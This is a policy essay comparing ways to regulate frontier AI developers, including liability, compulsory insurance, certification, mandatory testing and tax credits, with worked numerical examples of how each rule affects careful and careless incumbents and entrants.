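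Having no rule at all would help careless developers even more. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would have blocked. The ban, which Abiri notes never became law, would have spared entrants some paperwork, but a careful entrant would still have had to compete with rivals that saved money on safety.

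A single national regulator also gives lobbyists a single target. Large companies can afford to lobby in every state, but they can't count on winning in all of them. A mistake by one state also affects fewer people than a national one and gives other states a warning. States can keep these advantages and remove most of the extra cost by accepting one another's audits and reports, which they can do without Congress.

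### Helping entrants without lowering the minimum

Governments can reduce the fixed cost of compliance by paying for some of it. A public testing facility, with its own computers, secure rooms and specialists, would test models from developers that could not afford to build such a facility. Brundage and colleagues mention that regulators run test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions. Britain has the beginnings of an AI equivalent in the government's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Giving ten small developers a free basic assessment each year would cost $6 million at the top of the estimated price range. The facility would have to reserve enough staff time for newcomers, or the largest developers would use all of it.

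Developers can also share the cost of creating tests. If a set of tests for biological risks costs $5 million to develop, ten developers sharing one set would pay $500,000 each instead of $5 million each. Their results would also be comparable, which would make disclosure more useful to a careful developer. But shared tests would give all the developers the same blind spots, and developers may train their models to pass the tests. The organisation that runs the tests should therefore keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly. It should also let entrants help design the tests, since tests written only by the leading developers would probably suit their own models.

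Phasing in duties as a company grows would avoid the sudden jump in costs that discouraged French firms from hiring a fiftieth employee. A developer with less than $50 million in revenue might need a full audit every three years, a larger one every two years and one above $500 million every year. The required level of safety should be the same for every company, because a dangerous model does the same damage whoever made it, and a lower standard for entrants could let them gain customers by being less careful, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. A small developer whose tests reveal a dangerous ability should need the same safeguards as Google, even if the government pays for the tests.

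Those safeguards may cost more than the paperwork, and free testing does not reduce that cost. For example, protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service costs much the same whether the developer has ten customers or ten million. Governments could let small developers rent space in secure public data centres, which would turn part of that fixed cost into a fee based on use. An entrant that still could not afford to protect a dangerous model would have to build a less dangerous one or find a partner that could afford the protection.

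## Rules that pay for extra safety: liability, insurance, certification and procurement

A minimum standard doesn't reward developers for exceeding it. Governments can reward extra safety by making developers pay for the harm they cause, so that every reduction in risk saves them money, or by offering tax credits, contracts and prizes. In principle, both approaches suit careful developers better than a minimum standard does, but the size of the reward often depends on how rich a company already is.

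### Paying for harm

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm over the next year, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. The risk then costs the developer $100 million on average. Precautions that halve the risk save the developer $50 million, and halving it again saves another $25 million. Making the model safer still saves money, however safe it already is.

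This works only under strict liability, which makes a developer pay however careful it was. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice courts compare a company's behaviour with the best practice in its industry. A developer that matches its competitors' precautions may therefore owe nothing even after a disaster, so negligence works much like a minimum standard.

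In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that some liability almost certainly applies to frontier developers already. The main dispute is over harm that customers cause by misusing a model. Ball argues that developers should not be liable for this harm under either rule, just as a telephone company is not liable when somebody uses its network for fraud. His reason is that people use intelligence in almost everything they do, so a developer liable for every misuse of it would soon go bankrupt.

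The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a telephone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while AI developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some do it better than others. Ball's practical objections are more convincing. Only about half the money that American courts award for such harms reaches the victims, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries.

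Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company using Manus had harmed someone in America, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the harm. Liability can therefore make an incumbent pay for a start-up's carelessness.

### Companies too poor to pay

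If an entrant worth $500 million causes $10 billion in harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $9.5 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The table compares the entrant with an incumbent that could pay in full, assuming that precautions cost $20 million a year and cut the risk of such harm from 1% to 0.5%.

| Developer | Precautions | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
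| Careful incumbent | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Careless incumbent | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Careful entrant | $20 million | $2.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Careless entrant | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |

Without liability, both careful developers would be $20 million worse off than their careless rivals. With liability, the careful incumbent is $30 million better off than its careless rivals. The careful entrant is still $17.5 million worse off, because its precautions mostly prevent harm it could not have afforded to compensate.

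The careless entrant has the lowest costs, $65 million below the careful incumbent's, although its model is twice as dangerous. Strict liability therefore favours newcomers over incumbents, but it helps poorly funded, careless newcomers most. In Rogers's study of medical devices, too, liability did less to improve safety at small companies than at large ones. Limited funds also weaken liability's effect on the largest AI developers, since few companies could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

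### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines whether testing could make up for limited liability. In its model, a single developer chooses how far its algorithm departs from existing ones. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone immediately or first try it on a small group, which reveals the side effects. The developer then decides whether to keep selling it.

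A regulator that controls both testing and release can block the worst algorithms, but the developer still designs ones that are too novel, because it ignores most of the harm done by those the regulator lets through. Full liability produces the best outcome, since the developer then weighs harm to others as heavily as its own profit. But if the developer never has to pay more than its revenue, it takes too many risks before it knows what the algorithm does.

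Suppose a new model would earn $100 million in its first few months but has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion in harm during that time. The expected harm is $200 million, so a developer liable for all the harm would test the model first. If liability is capped at the $100 million in revenue, the developer expects to pay only $10 million and releases the model at once.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to test the model on a small group. If the test shows the model is harmful, a full release would cost the developer all its revenue, so it has nothing to gain by going ahead. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore concluded that mandatory testing combined with limited liability comes close to the best outcome. Testing wastes some time when an algorithm is safe enough to release immediately, but they expect it to take up only a small part of an algorithm's life.

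In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) later reached a different conclusion about approval. They assume that developers are more optimistic about risk than everyone else, and that regulators can't see what developers expect. A developer that puts the chance of harm in the example at 1% expects to pay only $20 million even under full liability, so it skips the test. The best policy is then approval in two stages. The regulator first allows a release or requires a test of a certain size, and then uses the results to permit or withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) keep this result in *Regulating artificial intelligence*.

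The two versions reach different conclusions about approval because the developer makes different decisions in each. In the 2025 version, the developer has already designed its algorithm, so it cannot make the overly novel choice that approval failed to prevent in the 2023 version. Real developers choose what to build and tend to be optimistic about it, which is a reason to combine approval with liability. Testing plays a part in both versions, but a small trial is unlikely to reveal that one user in ten million could build a weapon. If a test misses that danger, limited liability again gives the developer too little reason to worry about it.

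Both versions include only one developer, so we can't learn from them how these rules affect entry. But in the earlier example, mandatory testing would help the careful entrant by stopping the careless one from taking risks it doesn't have the money to cover. The test could double as a limited first release. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has let companies try new products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. An AI start-up that could sell to a small group during the test could more easily survive the wait.

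### Insurance as a private regulator

Governments could also require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer could pay for a disaster if the developer couldn't. If the entrant in the table had to buy $2 billion of cover, an insurer that measured risk perfectly and added nothing for its own costs would charge $20 million a year. Halving the risk would save the entrant $10 million in premiums, on top of the $2.5 million it would save without insurance, but the precautions would cost $20 million. They would pay for themselves only if the cover exceeded $3.5 billion.

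Insurers also have their own reasons to make clients safer. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) notes that lower risks let an insurer offer cheaper policies and lose less on those it has already sold. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. But a company may take less care once an insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard.

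Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, examined when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. These efforts seem to outweigh it most often for catastrophes. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. Insurers work hardest at prevention when a few large policies carry most of the risk. Specialists also do better than general insurers, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, tend to do better than insurers owned by investors. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums based on the inspections.

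Trout thinks insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI, because it has few developers and potentially enormous losses. But they won't do so unprompted, because they dislike new and fast-changing risks with almost no record of past claims. Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy cover, of perhaps $2 billion or more, for specified catastrophes. Ideally these developers would set up a mutual insurer, and if they couldn't agree on one, the government would force insurers to cover them jointly. A law that instead made many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover each, and let insurers exclude catastrophes, would achieve little.

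This could be very expensive for an entrant. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is more than the $70 million training run in the earlier example. A mutual should be cheaper, and Trout suggests requiring less cover from developers that do less business. That would make insurance affordable for a small developer, but it would also weaken the incentive to be safe.

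Trout would also stop developers from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If captives were allowed, the largest technology companies would insure themselves, and smaller developers would have to find expensive cover elsewhere. A ban would therefore protect entrants and preserve outside scrutiny.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, adds that a mutual could enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. But a newcomer would then have to buy compulsory insurance from a company that its competitors own, so the law would need to make the mutual accept every qualified developer on equal terms. Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer may prefer low safety standards where courts apply negligence, since a company that meets the usual standard is less likely to lose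 in court. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

Careful developers benefit only if insurers can recognise them. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, expect insurers to base premiums mostly on easily checked features, such as a company's size and the industry its products serve. Two developers of the same size would then pay about the same, even if their models were very different. Insurers could refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, as they already do in cybersecurity, but that would be another minimum standard.

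### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 withdrawing cover for AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to businesses' liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports how far such exclusions had spread by September. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

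*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers are also making separate cuts to AI cover in cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies, so a company may have no single policy that fully protects it. A blanket exclusion gives careful developers no advantage, because a business loses its cover however safe the model it uses is.

The largest developers can't buy enough cover either. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance also didn't cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic survived that shortfall, but a start-up with a similar one probably would not have.

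The prospectus also mentions uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If customers expect such promises because their own insurance policies exclude AI, they may prefer rich developers, whose promises are worth more. New insurers may ease this problem. PYMNTS describes a market forming to cover the excluded risks, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four measures to help it grow. But insurers can sell cover for a hospital's faulty chatbot much more easily than cover for an epidemic.

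### Competing certifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a different role for private companies in their 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". The government would license several private regulators, and each developer would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent better ways to supervise developers, including some that use AI.

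Ball builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would set safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Both schemes could lead developers to pick the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a certifier negligently fails to prevent a major disaster caused by one of its clients, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it certified would lose legal protection.

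That threat may be too weak. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $15 million a year in precautions, and the legal protection is worth $100 million. The developer would choose the lenient certifier unless its chance of losing the protection was above 15% a year. If the certifier had five clients and each had a 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of losing the protection would be only about 5%. It would be lower still if the government hesitated to expose several leading developers to lawsuits, as it might.

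A careful developer has less to gain from a lenient certifier, because it would take the precautions anyway. Careful developers might therefore choose a strict certifier, and customers could learn something useful from seeing that certifier's name. But many companies would probably prefer a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat seem to have done when they chose their own auditors. Assigning AI certifiers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would remove the competition for clients that both proposals depend on.

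The industry could also come to control certifiers, since most people who could judge a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting how many of them each certifier can employ. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of experts. They would do little to protect a certifier's independence if most of its income came from one or two large developers.

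### Who wants legal protection

Legal protection is worth most to companies that could afford to pay damages. Suppose all the harm in the earlier table comes from customers' misuse, and certification requires the $20 million in precautions plus $5 million a year in fees. Each certified developer then pays $25 million. Certification saves the careful incumbent $45 million, because it previously faced costs of $70 million. It saves the careless incumbent $75 million, even though that company has to start taking precautions.

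Joining the scheme would cost the careful entrant an extra $2.5 million, so it would stay out unless the certificate also brought in customers. The careless entrant would stay out too. A voluntary scheme would therefore make the careless incumbent safer and give it the largest reward, but it would not change the careless entrant, which liability also failed to make safer.

Protection would also remove the incentive to exceed the certifier's standard, because a certified developer that halved its risk again would save nothing in court. Ball mentions a version that protects developers only when an incident causes less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Developers would still have to pay for the worst disasters, where extra safety matters most. Incumbents would have less reason to join the scheme, but those that joined would still have a reason to make their systems safer.

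### Tax credits, contracts and prizes

Arbel's alternative, "catalytic regulation", rewards safety instead of punishing its absence. He argues that this is realistic at a time when many American politicians oppose anything that might slow the country in its competition with China. He proposes rewards for developers and their customers, modelled on programmes in other fields. The table lists four of these programmes with the results he reports.

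| Programme | Reward | Reported result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan Drug Act, 1983 | Tax credit for research on rare diseases | Hundreds of approved drugs | Companies also received seven years of exclusive sales |
| Energy-efficiency credits | Tax relief for buyers | Foreign manufacturers redesigned their products | Efficient products also reduce the buyer's bills |
| Baldrige Award | Public recognition for quality | Benefits about 820 times the cost | The agency that runs the award commissioned the estimate |
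| Workplace safety programme (OSHA) | A flag and a listing on a government website | Injury rates about 50% below the industry average | Only workplaces that meet its standards can take part |

These results make the rewards look promising but don't show how much each one changed companies' behaviour. The workplace programme is the clearest example, because safe workplaces find it easiest to join and its members might have had few injuries without it. In that case, the programme would still reward careful companies, but without making any company more careful.

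Arbel's tax credit would pay for part of a developer's safety research. He thinks the problem is how developers divide their money, not how much they have. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but the team got only 1% to 2%. A credit could change such decisions by making safety research cheaper than other work.

Who benefits would depend on how the credit is designed. Suppose a careful developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and a careless one spends $20 million. A 25% credit on all such spending would give them $25 million and $5 million, mostly for work they were already doing. If the credit covered only increases in spending, and the careless developer raised its spending to $100 million, it would get $20 million and the careful developer would get nothing. Crediting only increases would fund more new research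 per dollar, but it would reward developers that had neglected safety.

A start-up that makes no profit owes little or no tax, so an ordinary tax credit would not help it for years, if ever, but a credit that the government paid in cash would. Either kind would tempt developers to relabel other research as safety work, and Arbel wants auditors to prevent this. He doubts that companies would risk their reputations for a modest subsidy, but much research makes a model both safer and more capable, so even an honest developer may not know how much of it to count as safety work.

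Customers could receive credits too. If businesses got back 10% of what they spent on certified models, a certified developer could charge about 11% more than an uncertified competitor without its customers paying more overall. The credit could influence foreign developers that American states can't easily sue, as long as they want to sell to Americans. It would matter less for models that anyone can download for free. A larger credit for models with better safety scores would also reward developers for doing more than the basic certificate requires.

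The government is a large customer. Arbel cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. He proposes a charter that would give the safest developers priority for federal contracts, faster security clearance, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He compares this to Operation Warp Speed, which used federal money to speed up Covid vaccines. But showing that a vaccine works is much easier than showing that a model is safe. Officials could also use contracts to reward political allies.

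Faster approval would be especially valuable to entrants if governments introduced licences. Cutting a 30-day review to a week would save about $14 million for a start-up whose 10,000 rented chips sit idle during the review. Regulators should base the faster review on tests of the model, because a new developer has no track record.

Arbel suggests letting a developer patent a safety technique but requiring it to license the technique to everyone at a modest price, so that competitors can't copy the research without paying for it. If a method cost $30 million to develop and five competitors each paid $6 million to use it, the inventor would recover its costs. A royalty based on sales would be easier for small developers to afford than a flat fee.

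Prizes reward results whatever the winner's size. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and a public ranking of developers that solve recognised safety problems. Medal winners would have to publish some of their methods. He believes companies can't reliably fake this kind of prestige. A medal for a published method that other researchers can test would be hard to fake, but developers already train models to do well on rankings. Developers with no chance of winning would have no more reason to be careful than before.

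### Who gains from each design

The table summarises how each design would probably affect the four kinds of developer.

| Design | Careful incumbent | Careless incumbent | Careful entrant | Careless entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Gains on careless incumbents | Loses most | Gains little, because it has little to lose in court | Gains on everyone else |
| Mandatory testing with liability | Gains | Loses | Gains if it can afford the test | Loses its chance to gamble |
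| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Gains if premiums reflect safety | Loses if premiums reflect safety | Loses unless the cover is affordable | Loses, and may find no insurer |
| Certification for legal protection | Gains | Gains most, if it can pass | Gains little | Stays outside |
| Tax credit for safety research | Gains if existing work counts | Gains most if only increases count | Gains if the government pays in cash | Gains only if it starts doing the research |
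| Buyer credits and government contracts | Gains | Loses sales until it qualifies | Gains if certification is cheap | Loses sales |
| Faster approval for safer models | Gains | Waits longer | Gains most relative to its size | Waits longest relative to its money |
| Prizes | Gains if it wins | Little effect | Gains if it wins | Little effect |

A careful entrant benefits most from rewards that bring in cash or save time. Lower damages or taxes help it much less, since it could not have paid large damages and may not owe any tax. Governments can correct for this by paying tax credits in cash and letting small developers share the cost of certification. Governments would still need penalties for careless entrants, which can ignore voluntary rewards and release their models anyway.
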